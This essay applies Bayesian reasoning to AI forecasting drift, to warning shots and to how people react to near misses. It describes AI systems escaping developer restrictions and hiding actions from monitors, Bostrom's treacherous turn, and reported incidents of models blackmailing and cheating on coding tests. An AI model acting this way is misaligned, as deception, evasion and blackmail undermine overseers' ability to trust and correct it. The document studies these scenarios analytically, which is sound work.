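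Todd's explanation of his own error shows how a reasonable person could be wrong on many questions at once. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was sensible if both were equally likely, but it guaranteed that nearly all his forecasts would miss in the same direction, whichever trend continued. His second mistake is harder to excuse. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, but he had expected equal steps in percentage points. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better.

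Forecasts for 2025 alone were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. It was also right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI beat the forecast by 20 points. Forecasts for the Olympiad also improved as the date approached. In spring 2025, the median date from 21 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025. Their question was stricter than the tournament's because it required the model to be publicly available, yet they expected within months a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance three years earlier. So people may predict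 the next year of AI progress fairly well and still fail to compound that progress over several years.

Not everything has come early. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there have been none. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, was supposed to be an aggressive forecast. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace.

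### What the panel changed its mind about

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, is the closest thing available to a proper test of drift, because the Institute asked the same people a question from the first wave again. The question was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

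Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who considered 8 the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. These changes are modest, and many people moved the other way. About 15% of respondents raised their answer by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% changed it by one level or less.

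The question has a fixed date, and each answer is an average over possible levels, so a good reasoner's answer should on average stay the same. The rise is therefore evidence that the first answers were too low, but only weak evidence, because the 264 people all read the same nine months of news and their answers are not independent tests. If that news was unusually impressive, nearly everyone should have moved up a little, and the superforecasters, who started lower, should perhaps have moved more.

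Respondents in the same wave predicted the length of the software tasks AI could complete by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human and reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

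That result was still slightly below the experts' median forecast, but it accounted for more than four-fifths of the growth they had expected for the rest of the year, with more than seven months to go. Part of the jump came from the starting point, which left out the strongest model because METR had not yet measured it. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that figure was on track.

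One of the panel's best-known results is much harder to use. The first wave described three versions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and the Institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. One of critics' two objections was that the slow scenario already included household robots that make coffee and AI that handles half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option. The Institute replied that people were choosing the *best match*, which leaves room for slower worlds, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

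The second, more serious objection was that the survey had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely the scenario was to come true. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. The Institute accepted the point and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The older wording could mislead anyone looking for a trend, because a later survey that asked for actual probabilities could appear to show that experts had changed their minds when they had not.

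### Dates for AGI

Over the past decade, forecasts of when AGI will arrive have mostly moved earlier. The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which questions researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2061. In 2022, the date was 2060. In *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. That survey had 2,778 respondents and asked nearly the same questions as the earlier ones.

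In one period, the survey forecasts moved later. Some respondents were asked instead when all human occupations would be fully automated. In 2016 their forecast was about 120 years away, in the late 2130s. By 2022 it had moved to 2164, and in 2023 it was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why the answers to this question and the question about tasks should be 69 years apart. A 13-year change between surveys looks less impressive when a difference in wording can produce a 69-year gap.

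There are other reasons for caution about the shift from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 survey had about four times as many participants as the previous one and drew them from six publication venues rather than two, so some of the change could reflect who answered. The published dates also depend on analysts' judgement about how to handle the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

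The change was larger on Metaculus, where forecasters thought in 2020 that AGI was 50 years away and later gave it a 50% chance by 2031, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The Institute's panel is far more conservative. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, a median date of 2050. Given the remaining 20% chance that this doesn't happen by 2100, someone with those answers would not reach an even chance of AGI until about 2057. The panel's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The gap of two decades or more between the two groups may therefore be partly a disagreement about what counts as AGI.

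Median dates are also a problematic measure of drift because the averaging rule doesn't apply to them. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060. His median is 2030. Once he learns which date is right, his median will either stay at 2030 or jump to 2060, so on average it will move 12 years later, even though he made no mistake. Most AGI forecasts, including the panel's, have a long tail of late dates, so their medians should also move later on average. This makes the observed movement toward earlier dates more surprising. A cleaner test would be to ask the same people every year for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2040.

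The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its revisions more regularly than most forecasters. Its members moved their dates later during 2025. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its leaders, had a median of late 2029 for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved that median up to mid-2028, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. The update's subtitle refers to their earlier promise to update in both directions. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

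The next revision was much larger. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They had been forecasting when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning a system that would let a company do without any human researchers. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development.

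The group's 2026 revisions, taken alone, might suggest that it should have made the full change in January, but its own figures offer a partial defence. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, and an observation with a 4% chance can legitimately multiply a credence by as much as 25. The group's record for the year has small changes and one large shock, which is roughly how a well-behaved series can look. But the defence depends on the 4% having been reasonable, and the group now treats the miss as a sign that something in the model was wrong.

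### Estimates of catastrophe

Estimates of p(doom) did not rise in the researcher surveys, although AI's capabilities have repeatedly surprised forecasters. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date for AI that outdoes humans at everything moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys.

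This is weak evidence that anyone's view stayed the same. Each survey mostly reached different people. A median can also stay the same while many answers change, particularly at a round number like 5%, which people choose when they mean "unlikely but not negligible". The estimates are also extremely sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, it was one in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second, and no news about AI has moved a survey median by anything close to that factor.

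Individuals' announcements that they have changed their minds are also weak evidence of a trend. Carlsmith's estimate rose, and Christiano's concern about the near term has risen more recently. But people whose views haven't changed rarely write a post saying that, so a collection of announcements will show a shift even if most people still think what they did before.

According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the domain experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters were further off about AI progress, but the tournament's data give little reason to think the experts are therefore nearer the truth about extinction. When the Institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlations were all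 close to zero.

The surprises still matter to anyone whose low risk estimate depended on slow progress, but their effect is limited. For example, a superforecaster might have put the risk at 0.38% and the chance of AGI this century at 50%. Becoming certain that AGI would arrive this century would raise her risk estimate to at most 0.76%, unless she also thought an early arrival more dangerous than a late one.

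The panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, provides figures for the effect of speed. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is a different event from extinction and can include deliberate misuse. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's answers, each a conditional forecast that assumes a particular pace of progress up to 2030, were:

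| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, leaves out the moderate scenario. If she thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, her overall risk estimate is 4%. If a year of surprises convinces her that it is 50% likely, she should move to 6%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises her estimate by only half because she already assigned a 2% risk to slow progress. If her estimate rises to 15% instead, faster progress cannot be the whole explanation, since even certainty of rapid progress would take her only to 10%.

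No one can yet tell whether the panel has followed this arithmetic, because that would require asking the same questions again. The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about AI's possible benefits, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers topics such as life expectancy and economic growth. If experts now think rapid progress is more likely than they did in 2025, but their overall estimate of catastrophe has not risen, they may have failed to connect the two, or they may have learned something reassuring about safety. Distinguishing these cases would require their separate answers for each scenario.

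Comparing forecasts of AI catastrophe with outcomes will not soon show whether they are biased either. Suppose one forecast gave a 10% chance of catastrophe between 2022 and 2100 and another gave 1%, both spreading the risk evenly over the years. The first implies a 99.5% chance of no catastrophe in the first four years, and the second implies a 99.95% chance. Four years without a catastrophe therefore barely favour the second forecast over the first. A forecast of AI's score on a mathematics test, by contrast, can be shown to be badly wrong within months, which is why the evidence of bias is so much stronger for forecasts of capabilities.

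Forecasts of smaller disasters may be testable sooner. The ninth wave also included a question about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, if it happens at all, an even chance of happening by 2035. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance by 2035 at about 31%. Experts most commonly expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

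## What an incident, or its absence, should change

Someone who agrees with the panel's median expert that AI will probably cause a very deadly or costly event by 2050 still has to decide how much more to worry if one happens, and how much less to worry after each year without one. Both answers depend on how likely such an event is if AI is seriously dangerous and how likely it is if AI isn't.

### What an expected incident teaches

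Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After an observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | claim is true) / P(observation | claim is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. An observation raises a credence if this ratio is above 1, lowers it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the two probabilities are equal.

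Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She expects an AI system to get past its developer's restrictions within two years. She gives this a 95% chance if AI is seriously dangerous, but a 70% chance even if it isn't, because ordinary bugs and careless set-ups can also let a system out.

| Over the two years | Probability | Likelihood ratio | Her later credence |
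|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | 75% | 95/70, or 1.36 | 25.3% |
| No incident | 25% | 5/30, or 0.17 | 4% |

Her expected later credence is still 20%, as the averaging rule requires. Because she thought the incident was likely, seeing it would raise her credence by only about five percentage points, while not seeing it would lower it by 16.

Even if the incident is terrifying and newspapers cover it for weeks, that makes no difference to the calculation unless she thinks terrifying incidents are *relatively* more common when AI is seriously dangerous. Whatever likelihoods she had chosen, an event she considered 75% likely could not have raised her estimate above 26.7%, which is her 20% prior divided by 0.75.

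But a real incident has details she may not have expected. Suppose investigators discover that the system hid its actions from the people monitoring it. She would have expected this in 30% of incidents if AI is seriously dangerous and in 10% if it isn't, so the discovery triples her odds and raises her probability of serious danger to about 50%. If they find no concealment, her probability ends at about 21%, barely above where it began. She can therefore stay calm about most incidents and become very alarmed by a few, provided she can name the detail that distinguishes them.

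Incidents are also easy to overcount. Six incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, would raise her estimate from 20% to 61% if they were independent evidence. But if all six come from one flaw in one model, she should expect the other five after seeing the first, whether or not AI is seriously dangerous, so they should hardly change her estimate.

### The case against learning from dramatic events

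In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander made a general case against learning from dramatic events. His opening example is the possibility that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He imagines someone undecided between two theories, one that lab leaks have a 33% chance of causing a pandemic each decade, and another that the chance is 10%. Her overall estimate is about 21%. If she learns that COVID-19 was a lab leak, the more alarming theory becomes about three times as likely as the other, and her estimate for the next decade rises to about 27.5%. If she learns that it wasn't, her estimate falls to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of this one pandemic should make little difference to policy.

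Alexander applies the same reasoning to the attacks of 11 September 2001. An analyst in 2000 could have noted that small terrorist attacks came every few years and large ones about once a decade, and extrapolated to an enormous one perhaps every 50 years. The analyst could then have asked whether people would wish, after the enormous attack, that they had spent more on preventing it. If so, they should have spent the money before 2001. The attack would then have fitted the estimate and called for little change. Alexander thinks Americans were instead so surprised that they began to see terrorists everywhere, and that this contributed to the invasion of Iraq.

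We learn even less from a single case when the event is common. If 10% of people have sexually harassed someone, a community of 10,000 contains about 1,000 harassers, so a news story about one of them is almost no evidence about the community. Alexander also describes how his own movement, effective altruism, was told to learn opposite lessons from two scandals. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, critics told its members to denounce a deceptive chief executive early and to insist on strong boards. After OpenAI's board fell out with its chief executive, they were told that boards should be cautious and that nobody should accuse a chief executive of deception without firm proof.

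Alexander allows several exceptions. An event may remind people to revise an old estimate, or reveal something their model left out, such as a new group organising attacks. A few events are so improbable that one instance should change people's beliefs a great deal. Some events also bear on questions that aren't about frequency. Someone whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity has learned about the spouse's character, and should not treat the cheating as one data point among many.

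AI incidents may fall under this last exception more often than lab leaks do. A developer runs the same model in millions of conversations, so a clear case of one copy deceiving its users suggests that the others would do the same in similar circumstances. A leak from one laboratory is much weaker evidence about another with different staff and equipment.

Some of Alexander's readers replied that his argument works only for people who already had a sensible estimate. Suppose a man is 90% sure that laboratories are careful enough to keep the chance of a lab-leak pandemic to one in 1,000 per decade, and gives the other 10% to the theory that the chance is 33%. His overall estimate is 3.4%. Proof that COVID-19 was a lab leak should raise it to 32%. He ends up fairly close to the person in Alexander's example, but his estimate moves much further because he had been 90% sure of the wrong theory.

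People who have never thought about AI escaping its developer's control may rightly learn a lot from the first case they hear about. But much of what they learn was already available in other people's arguments and forecasts. Those are worth looking up, because people with no estimate of their own can't tell from one vivid incident whether such things happen every week or once in 20 years.

Another reader gave an example in which a small event justifies a large change in belief. A shopkeeper finds about $200 of stock missing every evening and assumes that is his daily loss from theft. Then he catches someone who took $500 of goods in one day without the evening count showing it. The $500 matters little, but the shopkeeper now knows that his counts can miss thefts, so the true loss could be many times higher. Similarly, an AI incident that the developer's monitoring missed makes every earlier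 month without a reported incident less reassuring.

### Why observers disagree about warning shots

Two people can accept all the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether it was a warning shot. The writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, explains this by calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police, though it could do neither. Some observers saw a machine that would be frightening if it were more capable, while others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily patch.

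Gwern compares Sydney's threats to those of a small child who coldly threatens to kill someone. Adults find the child funny because they know that children almost always grow out of it. Nobody has comparable experience of what weak AI systems become as they grow stronger. Observers who expect developers to remove such behaviour as systems improve will give Sydney's threats a likelihood ratio near 1, while those who think that patches only hide the cause will give them a much higher ratio. So the argument over the label is about whether a weak system's behaviour carries over to a strong one, and we can't settle that from the transcripts of Sydney's conversations.

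People also draw opposite conclusions from near misses. Gwern notes that some treat the Cold War's nuclear scares as proof of how close the world came to disaster, while others treat them as proof that such scares never lead to war. Both have a point, because a near miss can make crises seem more frequent but each one less likely to end badly. Suppose someone thinks a crisis is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, for an average of 30%. After a crisis ends peacefully, that average should fall to about 24%. But if she hadn't known that such crises occurred at all, she should also raise her estimate of how often they happen. If she raises it by more than about a quarter, her estimate of the total risk of war should rise.

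Gwern adds that investigators of industrial accidents usually find a string of earlier faults that people ignored because nothing bad followed. But nobody writes an accident report about a plant that had the same faults and no accident, so the reports alone can't show how well such faults predict accidents. To find that out, investigators would have to compare both kinds of plant.

People can also disagree about what an incident shows because they are comparing different hypotheses. In an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list six kinds of incident, including Anthropic's Claude models resorting to blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect these incidents if AI systems have alien drives, but not if making them nice is easy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu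 (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that all six are distinctly human failings, and so are better evidence for human-like drives.

Both claims can be true. Suppose someone begins with the credences in the first column below and thinks such a list of incidents would be 60% likely if AI systems have alien drives, 80% likely if they have human-like ones and 10% likely if they are easy to make nice:

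| Theory | Before the incidents | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 20% | 29% |
| Human-like drives | 30% | 59% |
| Easy to make nice | 50% | 12% |

The incidents favour human-like drives over alien ones, as Barnett and his colleagues say, but the credence in alien drives still goes up, because the third theory loses credence to both. Human-like drives are also not obviously safe in a system far more powerful than any human, so the total estimate of danger may rise by more than the first row suggests.

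### When nothing happens

In the earlier example, two years without an incident lowered the woman's credence from 20% to 4%. She assumed that seriously dangerous AI would nearly always cause a visible incident. Bostrom gives a well-known argument against that assumption in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a future in which driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake. Engineers make them smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, but it destroys them after they release it.

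In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a system whose goals conflict with people's cooperates while it is weak, then pursues those goals openly once it is strong enough to succeed. The turn can also happen without earlier plotting. Bostrom describes an AI built to make its sponsor happy, which gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have exposed the plan, because the AI had not yet thought of it.

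The woman can allow for this by dividing her 20% between two possibilities. She gives 10% to dangerous systems that are clumsy and have a 95% chance of causing a visible incident, as before. She gives the other 10% to dangerous systems that are patient and look just like safe ones, so the chance of an incident is 70%, the same as with safe systems.

| | Before | After an incident | After no incident |
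|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and clumsy | 10% | 13.1% | 1.8% |
| Dangerous and patient | 10% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Not seriously dangerous | 80% | 77.2% | 87.3% |
| **Total danger** | **20%** | **22.8%** | **12.7%** |

Two quiet years now reassure her much less, and nearly all her remaining worry is about patient systems. Further quiet years would never bring her total below about 11%, because a patient system would behave like a safe one during them. Incidents also become weaker evidence. An incident slightly *lowers* her credence in patient systems, so someone who mainly fears a treacherous turn can't treat every chatbot scandal as confirmation of that fear.

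Under the averaging rule, if an incident would raise her credence that dangerous systems exist, the absence of one must lower it, and if the absence would raise it, an incident must lower it. Suppose she thought dangerous systems would hide so well that two years without an incident were 50% likely if they existed and 30% likely if they didn't. Two years without an incident would then raise her credence from 20% to 29%, but an incident would have to lower it to 15%.

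Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) applies this point to testimony that Earl Warren, a Californian politician, gave in February 1942 about the supposed danger of sabotage by Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Yudkowsky grants that a secret network of saboteurs might well delay its attacks. But he argues that an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network, so it should have made Warren less sure that one existed.

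A commenter on the essay defended Warren's logic by separating disorganised saboteurs from a disciplined network waiting to strike. The absence of sabotage is strong evidence against disorganised saboteurs, so it can raise the probability of a disciplined network, just as quiet years raised the woman's credence in patient systems. But it must also raise the probability that there are no saboteurs, and it favours that explanation at least as strongly, so Warren still needed other evidence for the network.

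Theories of AI catastrophe need other evidence too. Barnett and his colleagues object that if a theory predicts nothing about earlier systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They argue that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. They compare suspecting that AI is only pretending to be nice to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because people have long experience of colleagues and know that poisoners are very rare, while nobody has experience of AI systems powerful enough to gain from betrayal. But their objection still has force, because if a theory fits any behaviour by today's systems equally well, that behaviour can't support it, and someone who is very confident in the theory must be relying on theoretical arguments.

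In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher compares Bostrom's treacherous turn to an argument made by sceptical theists. They accept that some suffering appears to serve no purpose, but deny that this is evidence against God, since God may have reasons that humans can't grasp. Bostrom similarly denies that an AI's apparent friendliness shows that it is friendly. Danaher worries that if an AI could also hide how intelligent it is, Google's self-driving cars or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson might already be hiding their intelligence and waiting to act. He thinks that either the idea is absurd and people should go back to trusting careful tests, or it is right and they should be even more alarmed than Bostrom, and perhaps stop all AI research.

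Likelihood ratios offer a middle way between these. Watson almost certainly lacked the ability to hide a goal, so its good behaviour was strong evidence that it was safe. As systems learn to recognise tests and plan around them, the same behaviour becomes weaker evidence. Much then depends on how long systems spend trying to deceive people but doing it badly. Danaher reports that Bostrom allows for a moment when an AI first conceives of deception, but thinks the AI could quickly hide the evidence. If so, the lack of incidents with earlier systems is very weak evidence about later ones. If this stage lasts for years, we should catch dangerous systems many times, and catching none would be a good reason to worry less.

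### Warnings that keep failing

Years without an incident can also discredit the people who warned of one. Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that people often lose more trust in the warnings than they should. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine, then ignores similar warnings at 250 and 500 milligrams. By then he has decided that the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 and dies. The doctor had said only that the smaller doses might kill him, and surviving each one was poor evidence that the next would be safe.

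How much trust a failed warning should cost depends on how confident it was. Alexander's example is the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine more powerful arms. On one theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of that response, and on the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds between them and sees three new weapons arrive without a nuclear strike should update as follows:

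1 × 0.98³ = 0.94

That lowers her credence in the dangerous theory from 50% to 48.5%. Even halving the odds of that theory would take about 34 uneventful deliveries.

A forecaster who gives a higher probability of disaster should lose trust much faster when the disaster doesn't happen. Alexander invents Penny Panic, who gives a 90% chance that the Republicans will end democracy if they win an election, while a listener puts it at 0.00001%. If the listener initially thinks Penny is as likely to be right as he is, his combined estimate is 45%. After three Republican terms in which democracy survives, it should fall to 0.09%. Listeners can only update this way if warnings include probabilities. When a campaigner says only that the next model "could be" catastrophic, listeners can't tell how much less they should trust the campaigner if the model is released safely.

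Alexander also distinguishes dangers that grow from those that don't. Any drug becomes toxic if the dose keeps rising, but there is no reason to think each election is more dangerous than the last. He puts AI in the first group and defends the supporters of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models. Critics had mocked them for worrying about ever larger models after smaller ones turned out to be safe. Alexander replies that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, so it is reasonable to check at each step whether it can do so yet.

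That reply is convincing for the abilities he mentions, but less so for a catastrophe caused by AI systems' own goals. A sceptic can agree that AI will keep getting more powerful and still think it has a small, roughly constant chance of turning against people. That sceptic can take a little reassurance from repeated safe releases, but someone who thinks the danger begins at an unknown level of ability learns only that AI hasn't reached that level yet. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that someone who is sure AGI would be catastrophic, but expects progress to stall first, should become *more* worried with every uneventful year in which AI keeps improving.

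### Four things an incident can show

So far the woman has asked only whether each incident makes serious danger more likely. But when an AI system gets past its restrictions, she can learn about its capability, its behaviour, its developer's care and society's response, and these can move her overall estimate in opposite directions. The escape may show that AI is more capable than she thought, and an investigation may suggest that the system was pursuing a goal nobody gave it. But the developer may also have noticed within minutes and published everything, and governments may have responded sensibly, which would be reasons to lower her estimate.

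To see how this can work out, suppose she breaks her estimate of a catastrophe into four probabilities, each assuming the ones above it, and multiplies them. She then considers the same escape with two different endings:

| | Before | Escape, handled well | Escape, handled badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| It has dangerous goals | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Developers fail to correct this | 70% | 60% | 80% |
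| Society fails to contain it | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| **Catastrophe** | **20%** | **18%** | **32%** |

An AI that escapes does the same thing whether people handle the escape well or badly, and in both cases an observer concludes that AI is more capable and more likely to have dangerous goals. But if people handle the escape well, she should end up slightly less worried than she was before it.

A company that monitors its systems closely and publishes what it finds will report more incidents than one that does neither, so judging companies by the number of incidents they report may make the most careful one look worst. A company's care is better judged by how it found an incident, how long that took and what it changed afterwards.

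She also can't know on the first day how well people will respond. If she thinks the good and bad endings are equally likely, she should move from 20% to about 25% when she hears of the escape, and then to 18% or 32% once she learns what the developer and governments did. In this example, the response changes her estimate more than the escape does.

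## How people and institutions respond to warnings

Someone who plans to start worrying about AI after a warning shot expects a visible incident to happen while there is still time to prevent something worse. They also expect people, including themselves, to understand it. Experiments on near misses give reason to doubt the second expectation, because people often feel reassured by events that should not have changed their views. Evidence from real disasters is more mixed.

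### Why close calls reassure people

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one, or a near miss, in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and judged the one who failed quite differently.

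In later experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to risk damaging it. Everyone saw data on how often the rover failed, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People who read it took more risks. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Carlsmith had the opposite reaction to language models, becoming more worried while his stated forecast stayed the same. After a harmless incident, a person can keep reporting the same p(doom) and still act as if the danger had shrunk.

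Near misses also make people less cautious about hurricanes. For *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin asked people to imagine that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area, and offered them flood insurance. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 people took part, in three groups. One group heard nothing about past storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and the third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of a near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none. A second study found that people who knew of a near miss were also less willing to evacuate. Newswise's *Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that specialists in risk analysis and natural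 disasters responded to near misses in the same way.

Finding a near miss reassuring can be reasonable. *Interpreting Near Misses*, by the risk consultant Peter Sandman, describes two situations that look alike. Suppose a factory's safety officer knows that one in 50 close calls with a chemical tank ends in an explosion. If close calls rise from five a year to ten, the expected number of explosions doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so she is right to be alarmed. But a worker who has no idea how many close calls end in explosions can reasonably think that hundreds of harmless ones show the safeguards are working. When the officer reports another close call as a warning, the report may reassure the worker. In the hurricane experiments, however, participants had information pointing to a high risk, which makes their extra confidence hard to defend.

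Nobody knows how many AI incidents would come before a catastrophe, or whether any would. A worried researcher and a sceptic can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same AI escape without either reasoning badly.

The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. But the second group was more cautious only in comparison with the first, which had been falsely reassured. Sandman points out that people who hear about a near miss that only luck kept from becoming a disaster are about as cautious as people who hear about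 no near miss. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found the same in another hurricane experiment. So a vivid account of how close the disaster came can cancel the false comfort, but these experiments give little reason to expect that it will leave people more worried than they were before.

People also differ in how they interpret the same event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures a person's tendency to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. The scores helped predict how people would respond to a near-miss scenario. People would therefore interpret an AI incident differently to some extent, even if they all heard the same account of it.

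Most of these results come from imagined situations, and behaviour in real ones is less consistent. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after many residents had evacuated. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that this false alarm played only a minor role in decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. By contrast, after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, residents who had escaped serious damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too, according to research described in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*.

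Tinsley (2023), in *Lessons learned in blood*, says that many and perhaps most man-made disasters follow near misses that organisations could have learned from. She blames some of these failures to learn on bad leadership and others on ordinary psychology. Peter Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better, and made more use of them, when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of its projects (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*). The space shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after foam struck its wing, launched in a period when staff reported few near misses.

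### Three Mile Island and COVID-19

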